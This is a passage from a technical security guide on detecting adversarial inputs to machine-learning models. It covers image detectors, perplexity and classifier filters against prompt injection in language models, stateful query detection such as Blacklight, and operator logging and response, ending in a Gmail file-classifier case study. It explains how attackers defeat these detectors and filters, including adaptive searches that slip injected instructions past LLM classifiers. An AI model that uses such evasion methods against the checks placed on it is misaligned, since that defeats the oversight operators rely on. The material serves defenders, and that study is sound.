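If two features have averages of 2 and 5 and spreads of 0.5 and 1, an image with feature values of 2.5 and 4 scores 2, while one with values of 4 and 5 scores 16. The score is a simple form of the Mahalanobis distance. OWASP cautions that an unusual input may be harmless and that some attacks use inputs that are not unusual.

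A reconstruction detector trains a second network to rebuild clean data and flags inputs that it rebuilds badly. *A Few Large Shifts* (Yun, Masukawa and colleagues, 2025) rebuilds the classifier's earlier layers from its last one. Attacks often leave the early layers nearly intact and change the later ones sharply. If an altered image of a dog ends up with the final features of a cat, the rebuilt early layers will look like a cat's and won't match the real ones. In the paper's measurements, 87.5% of attacks caused an unusually large jump between two layers, compared with 3.6% of harmless changes such as cropping.

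The last approach tests whether the explanation of a decision is stable. An attribution method estimates how much each part of the image contributed to the answer, and the detector masks the few parts that contributed most and checks whether the label changes. A clean image usually keeps its label because the rest of the object still supports it, while an adversarial image's label often changes. An attacker who knows about the test has to produce a wrong answer with a normal-looking explanation.

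### Filters for text

Gradient-guided token searches tend to produce gibberish, and a language model can measure how improbable a text is. The usual measure is perplexity. For a text of $T$ tokens $w_1,\dots,w_T$, it is

$$\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(w_t\mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})\Big).$$

A string of tokens has a perplexity of 20 if the model gives each token a probability of 1 in 20, and 10,000 if it gives each a probability of 1 in 10,000.

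An attacker can hide such a string in a long text, because adding 20 of these improbable tokens to 480 ordinary ones raises the perplexity only from 20 to about 26. A windowed filter avoids this by checking short stretches of the text separately. In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023), attacks optimised for low perplexity almost always passed the plain filter, but only 20% passed the windowed one. But about one in ten normal prompts also set off the filter.

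Perplexity filters fail against attacks written in fluent language. Google's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that a perplexity filter worked extremely well against an attack that produces unreadable strings but poorly against one that produces readable text. It also reports a risk of false alarms on code, web addresses and mathematics. *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026) tested perplexity filtering against fluent adversarial documents planted among those a language model looks up. The AUC was 55% on general questions, barely better than guessing. It was 20% on financial questions because the planted documents were more fluent than the real ones (average perplexity 11.4 against 20.1). Flagging low-perplexity documents instead would penalise the best-written real ones.

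Many products instead use a classifier, usually a small language model trained on examples of harmless text and known attacks. Nasr and colleagues tested four of these against injected instructions, using an automated search that received the detector's score after each attempt. The search succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of them and 71% of the time against the fourth. Many of the successful messages read like routine office notes, so a filter strict enough to catch them would also flag a lot of normal mail.

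*Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) argues that developers should combine signals that work in unrelated ways, and that a detector with a 10% better benchmark score is usually no harder to evade. Combining signals should make evasion harder, but perhaps not by enough, since Nasr and colleagues also got past combinations of filters.

Detection also has a theoretical limit. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, 2025) proves that for some language models, no efficient filter can distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones. The proof does not show that the models in use today are among them.

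### How ten detectors failed

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, defeated all ten detectors they took from seven recent papers, at a time when detection looked easier than robust classification. They considered attackers who don't know about the detector, attackers who know everything about it, and attackers who know how it works but lack its parameters.

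Their starting point was an attack that looks for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong label. It minimises

$$\|x'-x\|_2^2+c\cdot\ell(x'),$$

where $\ell$ falls as the chosen label gains on its closest rival, and $c$ balances the two goals. Some of the detectors failed against this attack even though it took no account of them. One, a network that read the classifier's internal layers, had caught 99% of simpler attacks. Against this one it caught 81%, and only by flagging 28% of clean images.

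To beat a detector on purpose, Carlini and Wagner changed the loss. For detectors that were separate networks, they treated "adversarial" as one more class. If $Z_i$ is the classifier's score for class $i$ and $D$ is the detector's output, with positive values meaning "adversarial", the extra class gets the score

$$(D+1)\cdot\max_i Z_i.$$

If the top class scores 10, the extra class scores higher, at 12, when $D$ is 0.2 and lower, at 8, when $D$ is −0.2. An ordinary attack on this combined network therefore finds images that fool both the classifier and the detector.

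One detector runs the network about 30 times with dropout, which switches off random parts of it, and flags inputs whose answers vary. How well it worked depended heavily on the loss used in the attack. When Carlini and Wagner added the variation to the loss as an extra class, the detector still caught 60% of the attacks, because the numbers involved differed by orders of magnitude and the search worked badly. They then left the detector out of the loss and attacked many copies of the network at once, each with random parts switched off. An image that fools all the copies produces little variation, and this attack succeeded 98% of the time.

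The table shows the average Euclidean length of the change that an attacker with full knowledge needed.

| Detector | Images | No detector | With detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra "adversarial" class in the classifier | Digits | 2.05 | 2.26 |
| Separate detector network | Digits | 2.05 | 2.31 |
| Network reading internal layers | CIFAR-10 | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| Density of training data in internal features | Digits | 2.05 | 3.81 |
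| Variation under dropout | Digits | 2.05 | 3.68 |

People begin to notice changes to the digit images at a size of 3.7 or 3.8. On CIFAR-10, dropout made the change needed to evade detection about five times larger, but it was still invisible. Carlini and Wagner considered dropout the only one of the ten detection methods that they had not completely broken.

A detector can appear to work because of a quirk in the dataset. One detector looked for unusual activity in the directions along which images normally vary least, and it worked well on handwritten digits. The digits in that dataset have black borders, and the detector was picking up border pixels that the attacks had slightly brightened, so an attacker could evade it by leaving the border alone. On CIFAR-10, whose images have no such borders, it found no difference between adversarial and clean images.

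Carlini and Wagner concluded that no known intrinsic property separates adversarial examples from ordinary inputs. Detectors that were neural networks did worst, presumably because an attacker can fool a second network the same way as the first. Carlini and Wagner advised researchers to test on more than handwritten digits, to attack the detector directly, and to report the detection rate at a false-positive rate of 1%.

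### The strongest recent detectors

Designers now often test their own detectors by attacking them. *USAD* (2026), *GraphRectify* (2026) and *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026) describe attacks that target the classifier and the detector together. Published figures from such tests usually show a sharp drop in detection.

The detector of Yun and colleagues combines the reconstruction test with a check on how much the output changes when the image is slightly transformed. On CIFAR-10, its AUC was above 99.8% against the fast gradient sign method and AutoAttack, as long as the attacks weren't designed to evade it. They then added its score to the attack's loss, with a perturbation budget of 8/255 and a threshold that flagged 5% of clean images. This attack failed to produce an undetected error on only 21% to 23% of the images that the classifier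 had originally got right. An older detector, BEYOND, also had an AUC of about 99% against ordinary attacks. In a similar test, a different adaptive attack failed on 13.8% of images with BEYOND and 33.7% with the newer detector.

Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Learning to Verify*, attacked four standard detectors, including one based on Mahalanobis distance and two on the model's confidence. Between 97% and 100% of successful attacks got past them. Their own detector is a second copy of the classifier, trained on attacks that target both copies. It flags an input if the second copy gives little support to the first's answer. Across three image sets, 51% to 57% of attacks within 8/255 got past it. When the attacker limited the Euclidean length of the change instead, about 95% got past it on two of the sets and 38% on the third.

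Nearly all of the improvement came from including attacked inputs in the training. Without them, 99.8% of attacks got through. The paper's more novel idea, using patterns of internal activity to guide the training attacks, improved accuracy on clean images, but slightly more attacks got through.

This detector is in effect a hardened classifier in a different role, and a hardened classifier alone might do better. With the detector, more than half of the attacks on CIFAR-10 caused an undetected error. The hardened network of Bartoldson and colleagues makes errors on about 26% of images at the same budget, even though it faced untargeted attacks. Its clean accuracy is also slightly higher than that of the ordinary classifier that the detector protects. However, the detector takes much less compute to train.

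Some detectors rely on a secret. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) reports detection rates of 84% to 90% against attackers who know its design but not a secret string of bits. A secret key is a legitimate defence if the operator can protect it, but an attacker may succeed without knowing it. Nasr and colleagues tested a text detector that runs the language model a second time with a hidden prompt. Their attack succeeded 76% of the time without knowledge of the method and 95% of the time with full knowledge.

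Independent tests are especially useful because designers have little incentive to break their own work. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) ran adaptive attacks on several defences against printed patches. The attacks easily bypassed one defence, SAC, but hardly affected another, PAD. According to the paper, this is because PAD looks for properties that patches need to work, so an attacker who removes them also weakens the patch.

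### Why detection is nearly as hard as classification

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, gives a general reason to doubt strong claims about detectors. Call a detector robust on an image at distance $\epsilon$ if it accepts the clean image with the right label, and either rejects or correctly labels every version within $\epsilon$. Tramèr shows how to turn it into a classifier that never rejects anything and is robust at distance $\epsilon/2$:

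1. Run the detector on the input. If it accepts the input, return its label.
2. If it rejects the input, search everything within $\epsilon/2$ for an input that it accepts, and return that one's label.
3. If there is no such input, guess.

Suppose an attacker has moved a clean image $x$ by at most $\epsilon/2$ to $\hat{x}$. The search will always find an image that the detector accepts, because $x$ itself is within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ and the detector accepts it. If the search finds some other image $x'$ first, $x'$ is also within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$, so it is within $\epsilon$ of $x$. The detector accepts only images that it labels correctly within that distance of $x$, so the answer is right whichever image the search finds.

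The same idea is behind error-correcting codes, which can correct half as many errors as they can detect. Tramèr also proves the converse, that a classifier robust at $\epsilon/2$ gives a slow detector robust at $\epsilon$.

The constructed classifier is far too slow to use. For a CIFAR-10 image and a detector robust at 8/255, it searches changes of up to 4 levels in each of 3,072 values, which means 9 settings per value and about $10^{2931}$ images. But it needs no more training data than the detector did, and researchers in 2021 knew of no way to make a classifier much more robust just by using more computing time on each input. A detector that is robust at 8/255 on 90% of images would imply a classifier with 90% robust accuracy at 4/255, when the best result without extra data was about 79%. Designers who report such a detector have either made a breakthrough in classification or tested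 it with too weak an attack.

Tramèr applied this check to 14 published detectors. He calculated a lower limit on the accuracy each one claimed by subtracting the false-positive rate, the share of missed attacks and the classifier's ordinary error rate from 100%. Twelve of the 14 implied a classifier better than any that existed. The five examples below give budgets as either the largest change to any pixel value or a Euclidean length.

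| Detector's method | Images and budget | Accuracy claimed with detection | Best classifier at half the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing | ImageNet, length 1.0 | at least 67% | 54% |
| Distance in internal features | CIFAR-10, 20/255 | at least 81% | 59% |
| Density of training data in internal features | CIFAR-10, length 2.7 | at least 43% | 36% |
| Activity in low-variation directions | ImageNet, 10/255 | at least 76% | 30% |
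| Stability of the explanation | ImageNet, 2/255 | at least 30% | 55% |

Carlini and Wagner had already broken ten detectors, including the density detector and the one based on low-variation directions. The explanation-based detector passes the check, but only because the claim made for it is modest.

An assessor can use the same check on new claims. Yun and colleagues report that with a hardened classifier behind their detector, about 93% of correctly classified images survived the adaptive attack at 8/255. Assuming that classifier is 85% accurate on clean images, the accuracy with detection is at least 0.85 × 93% − 5%, or about 74%. This is below what classifiers already achieve at 4/255, so the claim is plausible. Passing the check doesn't confirm the claim, and Yun and colleagues list stronger attacks on the detector as future work.

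The result doesn't prove that any particular detector fails, and it allows for detection to work at up to twice the perturbation budget of classification. Nobody has found a fast version of the construction, and Tramèr thinks this approach is unlikely to yield one. The proof also doesn't cover patches, because it needs a measure of distance in which two small steps add up to at most one step of twice the size. Two small patches in opposite corners don't make one patch of twice the size, so the proof doesn't rule out results such as PAD's.

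The premise about computing time has also become less certain. *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2025) proves that a defence that does extra computation after seeing the input can be strictly stronger than any fixed model. The proof relies on cryptographic assumptions and applies to a specially constructed task in which an input can have many valid answers. It would still be surprising if a simple statistical test on a network's features could be turned into a record-breaking image classifier.

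### The base-rate problem

Even a detector that keeps its accuracy under attack can be useless if attacks are rare. Suppose a product receives 10 million inputs, of which 100 are adversarial. A detector that catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of everything else raises 95 true alarms and 99,999 false ones. A reviewer would have to check more than 1,000 alarms for each real attack found.

The table shows how this changes with the false-positive rate, assuming the detector still catches 95% of attacks and each alarm takes two minutes to review.

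| False-positive rate | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99,999 | 0.09% | 3,336 hours |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 0.9% | 336 hours |
| 0.01% | 1,000 | 9% | 37 hours |
| 0.001% | 100 | 49% | 6.5 hours |

If the 10 million inputs arrive over a month, one person could handle the alarms at a false-alarm rate of 0.01%. For about half of the alarms to be real, the rate has to be around 0.001%. The recent detectors described above were mostly tested at 5%, which would mean about 500,000 false alarms.

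Lowering the false-positive rate also means catching fewer attacks. When Vashagh and Razavi-Far lowered theirs from 5% to 1% on CIFAR-10, the share of attacks within 8/255 that they caught fell from 39% to 22%. A low rate also requires a lot of clean data. Yun and colleagues choose their threshold from the scores of $n$ clean inputs and can't guarantee a rate below $1/(n+1)$, so guaranteeing a rate of one in 100,000 takes at least 99,999 clean inputs. The guarantee no longer holds if the ordinary inputs change, for instance because customers start using a new camera. In their tests, a threshold set on the old data could flag too many of the new images until they recalibrated it.

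All of this depends on the number of attacks, which nobody knows. Successful attacks often go unnoticed, and a transfer attack may involve only one input. Checking random samples by hand doesn't help much at these rates, because a reviewer would look at about 100,000 inputs, on average, to come across one attack, and might not recognise it. A classifier that is 99% accurate makes about 100,000 ordinary mistakes on 10 million inputs, and a wrong label caused by an invisible perturbation looks like any other mistake.

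The operator can't work out the number of adversarial inputs from the alarms either. If the true false-positive rate were 1.01% instead of 1%, the detector would raise about 1,000 extra false alarms, ten times the number of real alarms. Yun and colleagues aimed for a false-positive rate of 5% in one test and got 5.6%, a far larger error.

The problem largely disappears when attacks are common. If a tenth of the 10 million inputs were adversarial, as might happen with a spam filter, the same detector would raise 950,000 true alarms and 90,000 false ones.

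### What a detector is still good for

A detector can make an attack harder. Yun and colleagues found that for nearly all the images they examined, the changes that fooled the classifier also tended to raise the reconstruction score. An attacker has to balance fooling the classifier against keeping that score low, which may take a larger perturbation or more attempts. A printed patch leaves less room for this compromise because it already has to work in many conditions.

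Detectors also catch attackers who haven't adapted to them. In one test, a query attack reduced an undefended classifier's accuracy to 5.5%. The same attack, which ignored the detector of Yun and colleagues, failed on 97.6% of images when that detector was in place with a false-positive rate of 5%. Nasr and colleagues consider text filters worthwhile against unsophisticated attackers, even though they broke every filter they tried. Real attackers often copy one another, so a filter trained on known attacks should stop many of them.

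Whether a detector is practical also depends on what happens after an alarm. A bank that opens 100,000 accounts a year can ask the 1% of applicants it wrongly flags to record their video again, which takes each of them a few minutes. Having an analyst review every alarm would be far more expensive. There is no time for human review in a moving car, but the car can wait for the next frame or slow down slightly, as long as false alarms don't make it brake in traffic. In a busy product, people should review only alarms that coincide with something else suspicious, such as a new account, a large payment or signs of repeated probing.

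The detector gives attackers a new target. Marshall and colleagues describe attackers who set off large numbers of false alarms to overwhelm the people monitoring a system, and suggest limiting the number of alerts from any one source. An operator should also decide in advance what the product does when the review queue is full. If the product then accepts flagged inputs automatically, an attacker can fill the queue with harmless decoys before sending the real attack.

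## Detecting repeated probing and limiting the damage

An operator is unlikely to recognise one well-made adversarial input. A query attack is easier to notice because it sends hundreds or thousands of nearly identical inputs. Stateful detection looks for this pattern by storing a compact fingerprint of each query, comparing each new query with the stored ones, and flagging the new query if it has too many near-copies. This can work only if the model stays on the operator's servers, since anyone with their own copy can probe it in private.

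### From separate histories to a shared one

*Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) describes the first detector of this kind, which keeps a separate history of queries for each account. A neural network turns each image into 256 numbers, so that similar-looking images get similar numbers even if one is slightly rotated or shifted. The detector averages the distances from a new query to the 50 nearest queries in the account's history, and if the average is too small, the service bans the account.

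One label-only attack needed about 14,700 queries to succeed and set off 288 detections, so the attacker would have needed roughly 288 accounts. Attackers can disguise their queries, for example by randomly changing the brightness of each one. The best disguise Chen and colleagues found reduced detections to 97.

These figures mostly reflect how many queries the attacks needed. The detector can't flag an account until it has stored 50 queries from it, so the undisguised attack used up one account for about every 51 queries. An attack that needs fewer queries would therefore use up fewer accounts.

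Li, Shan and colleagues (2020), in *Blacklight*, assumed that attackers can open as many accounts as they like. Their system, which reached its final published form in 2022, therefore keeps one history for all accounts. It handles each image in four steps:

1. Round every pixel value, so that tiny changes disappear.
2. Slide a window of 20 or 50 values along the image and compute a hash of each window. A hash is a short code that is easy to compute from the data but practically impossible to turn back into it. The operator mixes in a secret value so that outsiders can't predict the hashes.
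3. Keep the top 50 hashes in numerical order as the fingerprint.
4. Flag the query if more than 25 of its hashes match those of any one earlier query.

Blacklight refuses flagged queries instead of banning accounts, so an honest customer loses only one answer to a false alarm. In tests, none of five attacks succeeded within 100,000 queries, and the system usually detected an attack after two to seven queries. Because it clears its history once a day, an attacker could stop at each refusal and resume after the next reset, but completing an attack this way would have taken about three years.

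### How attackers learned from refusals

An attacker can also learn about the detector from each refusal. *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (Feng, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) presents an attack that uses this information. The attacker first sends copies of an image with random noise added and searches for the smallest amount of noise that the service usually accepts. If the service refuses most copies at a noise level of 4 and accepts most at 8, the attacker tries 6. The attacker then runs an ordinary query attack with steps of about the size found in this search, and replaces any refused query with a new random one.

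Queries that are farther apart give an attacker less precise information, but usually enough for the attack to succeed. On CIFAR-10, one attack needed about 900 queries against an unprotected model and 1,540 against one protected by Blacklight. At typical prices of $1 to $1.50 per 1,000 queries, the extra 640 or so cost less than a dollar. In the most expensive case, the defence added about $18 to the cost of the attack.

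The table shows the highest attack success rates that Feng and colleagues measured against four defences. PIHA resembles Blacklight but uses a different kind of hash, and IIoT-SDA protects a malware classifier.

| Defence | History | Response | Unmodified attacks | Adjusted attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | One per account | Ban the account | 98–100%, using 2 to 21 accounts | Not needed |
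| Blacklight | Shared | Refuse the query | 0% | 99–100% |
| PIHA | Shared | Refuse the query | 39% | 99–100% |
| IIoT-SDA | One per account | Refuse the query | 91% | 100% |

Making Blacklight more sensitive didn't help much. Its false-positive rate rose from 0.2% to 0.9%, and all the adjusted attacks still succeeded more than 63% of the time. In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023) derived upper limits on the detection rate for a general class of similarity measures and showed how detection trades off against false positives.

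### One attack spread over 1,000 accounts

Suppose an attack needs 10,000 queries to get one altered image past a classifier, and the attacker spreads them evenly over 1,000 accounts. Each account sends ten queries, so it looks like a customer who tried the service briefly and left. A detector that needs 50 stored queries per account can't flag any of these accounts, and 200 accounts would have been enough to avoid it. A limit of 100 queries a day per account has no effect either.

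Per-account limits force the attacker to obtain accounts, which may cost more than the queries. At $1.50 per 1,000, 10,000 queries cost $15. If the service requires a phone number for each account and the attacker can get numbers for 10 cents each, 1,000 accounts add $100. If it requires a payment card not used on another account, and cards cost the attacker $5 each, 1,000 accounts add $5,000.

With a shared history, the service would compare all 10,000 queries with one another and might flag the second one. The main technical difficulty is searching that history. Li and colleagues found that comparing one photograph with a million earlier ones pixel by pixel took 23 minutes on a server, while looking up hashes among 100,000 fingerprints took a few milliseconds. Storage is a smaller problem. A Blacklight fingerprint takes up to 1,600 bytes, so a service that receives a million queries a day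 would store up to 1.6 GB a day, or up to 144 GB if it kept them for 90 days.

At a false-positive rate of 0.2%, the same service would refuse 2,000 honest queries a day. The real number could be higher, because honest customers also send near-copies. Security cameras produce them all day, people retake bad photographs, and thousands of unrelated users may upload the same popular picture. An attacker normally learns nothing new from an exact copy, so the service can repeat its earlier answer and leave the copy out of the count.

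Comparing queries across customers also creates privacy risks. Chen and colleagues warn against storing users' queries for longer than necessary. Hashes are safer to keep than images, especially if the operator changes the secret value at every reset. But if the service refuses a picture because another customer sent a similar one, the sender may learn that someone else has it. That could matter for medical scans or identity documents. A company that processes scans for several hospitals may have to keep each hospital's query history separate, and would then miss an attack spread across hospitals.

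### Defences and attacks since 2024

*Query Provenance Analysis* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) judges a whole chain of queries instead of one pair at a time. The system links each new query to the most similar earlier one, so a query attack forms a tree, with a cluster of trial queries around one image, a step to a new image and another cluster around that. The tree remains visible even if the attacker keeps every pair of queries just far enough apart to avoid a refusal. Feng and colleagues' attack succeeded 4% of the time against this system and 78% of the time against Blacklight. The system's false-positive rate was 0.04%. However, both evasion strategies in the tests are older than the defence, so the result is weak evidence of how the system would perform against an attacker who tries to disguise the tree.

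*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) adds a second clue, a trend in the model's confidence over time. Each query in an attack depends on the answers to earlier ones, so the confidence tends to drift. Stills from a security camera can be as similar to each other as attack queries are, but the model's confidence on them usually varies without a trend. The system collects groups of at least 15 similar queries and applies a statistical test for a trend in their confidence scores. The operator can read these scores internally, so the test also works when customers see only labels.

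On a mixture of ImageNet pictures and camera stills, this system wrongly flagged an average of 6% of the ordinary images, while Blacklight wrongly flagged 42%. More than a quarter of the ordinary images were camera stills, which makes the test unusually hard. Even so, 6% is too high for most services to refuse flagged queries automatically.

The evidence that the system withstands adaptive attackers is weak. Lee and colleagues ran two of Feng and colleagues' adjusted attacks against it, and neither succeeded. But on CIFAR-10, Lee and colleagues' versions of these attacks also failed every time against Blacklight, while Feng and colleagues had reported success rates of 82% and 98% against it.

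Attacks have improved too. Lee and colleagues got past Blacklight by changing one value in every window by about one rounding step, which gives most windows a new hash. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that needs only labels. It makes its first guess without any queries, using the image's patterns of coarse and fine detail, and then adjusts whole regions at a time. Blacklight detected none of these attacks. Operators who install Blacklight today can expect it to stop only attackers who use older tools unchanged.

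### Attacks with no probing to detect

A transfer attack may send the target only one finished image, so the target's query history contains no near-copies and no threshold would detect the attack. An attacker who trains a substitute model on the target's answers must query the target, but can use varied pictures that look like normal use.

Chen and colleagues therefore recommend combining stateful detection with a model hardened against transferred examples. In their test on CIFAR-10, hardening reduced the success rate of one transfer attack from 73.8% to 14.4%. It also raised the error rate on clean images from 7.8% to 14.6%.

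Some attackers don't care which image the model gets wrong. A classifier with 92% accuracy misclassifies about one ordinary picture in 13, so these attackers can send unrelated photographs until it gets one wrong.

### Controls around the model

Because attackers can get past these detectors, the operator also needs controls that make probing less informative or success less profitable.

Returning a label without a confidence score removes the signal that guides score-based attacks, so attackers usually need many more queries. It also prevents customers from using the scores to set their own thresholds. Label-only attacks can still succeed. In Feng and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, one got past Blacklight 81% of the time, with an average of 145 queries. For services that have to return scores, *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) and *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*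 (2026) propose defences against score-based attacks. Other services can reveal very little. For example, Raff and colleagues suggest that a face-recognition service answer only "match" or "no match".

Delays between calls offer limited protection. If each account has to wait 10 seconds between queries, 10,000 queries from one account take 28 hours, but an attacker who rotates through 1,000 accounts hardly has to wait. If the service instead delays every answer by 10 seconds, an attacker who sends the 10,000 queries in batches of 100 needs 100 rounds, or about 17 minutes. A delay mainly gives staff time to act on an alarm, so it is of little use if nobody monitors the alarms.

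**A second signal** should depend on something that the altered input doesn't affect. A bank could check the applicant's device and payment history as well as their face. Raff and colleagues give another example, a translation service customer who appears to live in France but tries many language pairs that don't include French. If an attack fools the classifier half the time and an unrelated check misses one attack in ten, only 5% of attempts get past both. Two similar checks help much less. When Feng and colleagues combined two such checks, Blacklight and PIHA, one adjusted attack still succeeded 95% of the time.

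**Human review** works well against faint perturbations, because a person still sees what the picture shows. It is too expensive to use for every decision, and attackers will try to stay below whatever limit triggers it. A bank that reviews transfers above $10,000 should expect attackers to try transfers of $9,900, so it should also apply the limit to each customer's weekly total.

**Limits on what one output can trigger** reduce the damage even if nobody notices the attack. If a new account can move at most $500 in its first month, criminals who open 100 accounts by fooling the identity check can take at most $50,000 that month. The bank also has that month to discover the fraud before they can take more.

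Companies that publish a model or build on a public one can make attacks harder by **keeping the deployed weights different from the released ones**. If the company trains the deployed version further on private data, attackers who compute gradients on the public version need their attacks to transfer to the deployed one. Raff and colleagues cite research in which attackers with imperfect knowledge succeeded at most 33% of the time, compared with 100% for those with full knowledge. But a lightly retrained copy may keep most of the original's weaknesses, so a tester should build attacks on the public weights and run them against the deployed model before the company relies on the difference.

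### What to log and which alarms to set

An investigator has to be able to reconstruct what someone sent, what the model answered and what happened next. For each query, the operator should log:

- the time, account, payment method, network address and device;
- the fingerprint, the closest earlier match and how similar the two were;
- the exact version of the model and of any step that prepares its input;
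- the answer returned and all the scores, including any the customer didn't see;
- any detector flags, the action the product took, and a reference number that staff can connect to a later complaint or loss.

The operator can keep full inputs only for flagged queries, costly decisions and a random sample, and delete the rest on a fixed schedule.

Each of the alarms below can also have an innocent cause.

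| Alarm | What it may mean | Innocent cause |
|---|---|---|
| A group of near-copies, from any accounts, with a trend in the scores | A query attack in progress | A camera watching a scene at dusk |
| Many queries on which the top two classes nearly tie | A search along the decision boundary | Blurred or ambiguous pictures |
| A burst of refusals, then similar queries that are farther apart | Someone measuring the detector | A customer retaking a bad photograph |
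| Many new accounts that share a card, device or address | One attacker with many accounts | A school or an office |
| A blocked input followed by a near-copy that the model accepts | A successful attack | A customer who fixed a real problem |

The last alarm is the most urgent, and if there is time, staff should check it before the product acts on the model's answer. The second alarm may come late because, as Lee and colleagues point out, an attacker whose queries are already near the decision boundary has almost succeeded.

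### Confirming a suspected case

No single test proves that an input is adversarial, but a few checks can settle most cases:

1. Put the queries in order and enlarge the differences between them. In an attack, changes that helped tend to stay and the others disappear. Camera stills differ mainly where something in the scene moved.
2. Ask a person to label the last input without seeing the model's answer. If the person and the model agree, the attacker hasn't succeeded yet.
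3. Run that input through the logged version of the model again, then through a separately trained one. If only the deployed model gets it wrong, an attack is more likely, but a strong attack may fool both.
4. Shift or blur the input slightly. Query attacks often stop just past the decision boundary, so a small change may bring back the right answer.
5. Look for an ordinary explanation, such as a customer testing the service before buying it. If the account looks genuine, ask them.
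6. Search the logs for the same input elsewhere, and find out whether the product acted on it.

### Responding

The first step is to save the input exactly as it arrived, because resizing or compressing it can remove the perturbation. The matching logs and a copy of the model version should be saved with it.

If harm is imminent, the operator should block the accounts and reverse the decision at once. Otherwise, a short delay before responding makes it harder for the attacker to work out which query was detected. Chen and colleagues suggest letting bans take effect only at preset query counts, each 10% higher than the last, so the delay gives the attacker at most 10% more queries.

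Sending suspected attackers false answers is riskier. Feng and colleagues point out that if the service answers flagged queries with random labels, an attacker can get a wrong label for an unaltered image by sending it twice. Honest customers flagged by mistake would also get wrong answers.

The operator then tests whether the saved input still fools the current version, whether it fools other products that use the same model, and whether it still works after a small change. If a simple rule can't stop the attack, the operator should retrain the model, adding both the saved input and new attacks made against the current version to the training set. Finally, the operator repeats the risk rating, as it should after any sign of probing.

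### When no alarm goes off

Transfer attacks and careful probing may never trigger an alarm, so the first sign of an attack may be a complaint, such as a user reporting a phishing email in their inbox or a customer finding an account opened in their name. Support staff need an easy way to attach the reference number and pass the case to someone who can examine the model's decision. One complaint usually means an ordinary mistake, but several similar ones in a week are worth investigating.

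Random audits easily miss rare attacks, so the operator should also sample more heavily from the decisions where a mistake would do the most damage. Suppose a lender approves 100,000 loans a month and 20 of them are frauds that fooled the model. A random sample of 500 would contain 0.1 of these frauds on average. If all 20 are among the 1,000 largest loans, a random sample of 500 from that group would contain about ten. The lender should still check some small loans at random, because fraudsters may have learned to avoid large ones.

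Downstream losses, such as unpaid loans, disputed card payments or infected phones, are harder to overlook but take longer to appear. If a fraudulent loan takes 90 days to default and the lender deletes its logs after 30, it can't check whether the applicant fooled the model. Operators should keep records of high-stakes decisions for longer than losses usually take to appear.

The operator can also measure how many attacks its alarms miss. A tester attacks the live service from ordinary-looking accounts, without warning the staff who watch the alarms and with safeguards to protect customers. If only three of ten such attacks raise an alarm, a month without alarms is weak evidence that nobody has attacked the service.

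## The whole procedure applied to Gmail's file-type classifier

In October 2025, researchers at Google and Google DeepMind published a security test of Gmail's attachment scanning, *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*. They attacked one model in the scanning system, got a malicious file through the whole system, compared six defences and helped put the last one into production. Few other published studies apply so many of the steps described above to a deployed model.

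### The system and its attacker

Gmail checks attachments in three stages. A fast scan checks for signs of known malware. One or more classifiers then identify the file's type, such as a PDF or a Windows program, and send the file to a scanner for that type. These specialised scanners are too slow and use too much compute to run on every file, so a malicious file with the wrong label may never reach the scanner that would have detected it.

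One of these classifiers is Magika, a small neural network that Google released to the public in February 2024. Its first version, described in *Magika* (Fratantonio, Invernizzi and colleagues, 2024), reads only 1,536 bytes of a file, however large the file is, taking 512 each from the beginning, middle and end. The model gives a probability for each of 113 file types. If no type reaches its confidence threshold, Magika outputs only "text" or "unknown". It is about 99% accurate and takes about 6 milliseconds per file. According to Google's *Magika* (2024), the model helps route hundreds of billions of files a week, and its accuracy lets Google run its specialised document scanners on 11% more files.

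Fratantonio and colleagues warned that attackers could use the public model to work out small changes that would make it misclassify a file. Gmail adopted the model anyway because it recognised many file types better than the older tools. The production version had the same weights as the public one, so anyone could download the model and compute its gradients.

The attacker wants someone to open a malicious attachment. They can change any bytes as long as the file still opens and does its damage, and they can practise by sending files to their own accounts. Besides Magika, they must get past the scan for known malware, rules about file names, older file-type detectors, and the recipient's computer and judgement.

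Criminals already disguise file types by simpler means. Koch, Dixon and colleagues (2024), in *Where the Polyglots Are*, searched public threat reports and found 15 attacks that used polyglots, files that are valid in two formats at once. Making a polyglot requires knowledge of file formats but no gradients. A system that recognises only the harmless format may never scan the other one. In one attack, which spread a banking trojan called IcedID, the file opened a harmless help window while its hidden half ran in the background.

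### A first rating

The grades in this example are illustrative and don't come from Google or the researchers. The event being graded on the earlier five-by-five grid is that altered bytes send a campaign's attachments to the wrong scanner and users get infected. If a successful campaign does about $1 million of damage, the impact grade is 4.

The likelihood is harder to judge. Attackers have a strong motive, the model's weights and a free way to practise, but they also have easier methods. No campaigns of this kind are publicly known, though a misrouted file causes no error that would reveal one. A reasonable guess is one attack a year, which is grade 3, with a range from 2 to 4. That gives a risk score of 12, which is medium, with a range from 8 to 16, where 16 is high.

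### Testing the model, then the product

The researchers used 1,130 files, ten of each type. They adapted greedy coordinate gradient, the token search described earlier, to change bytes within a file instead of adding text at the end.

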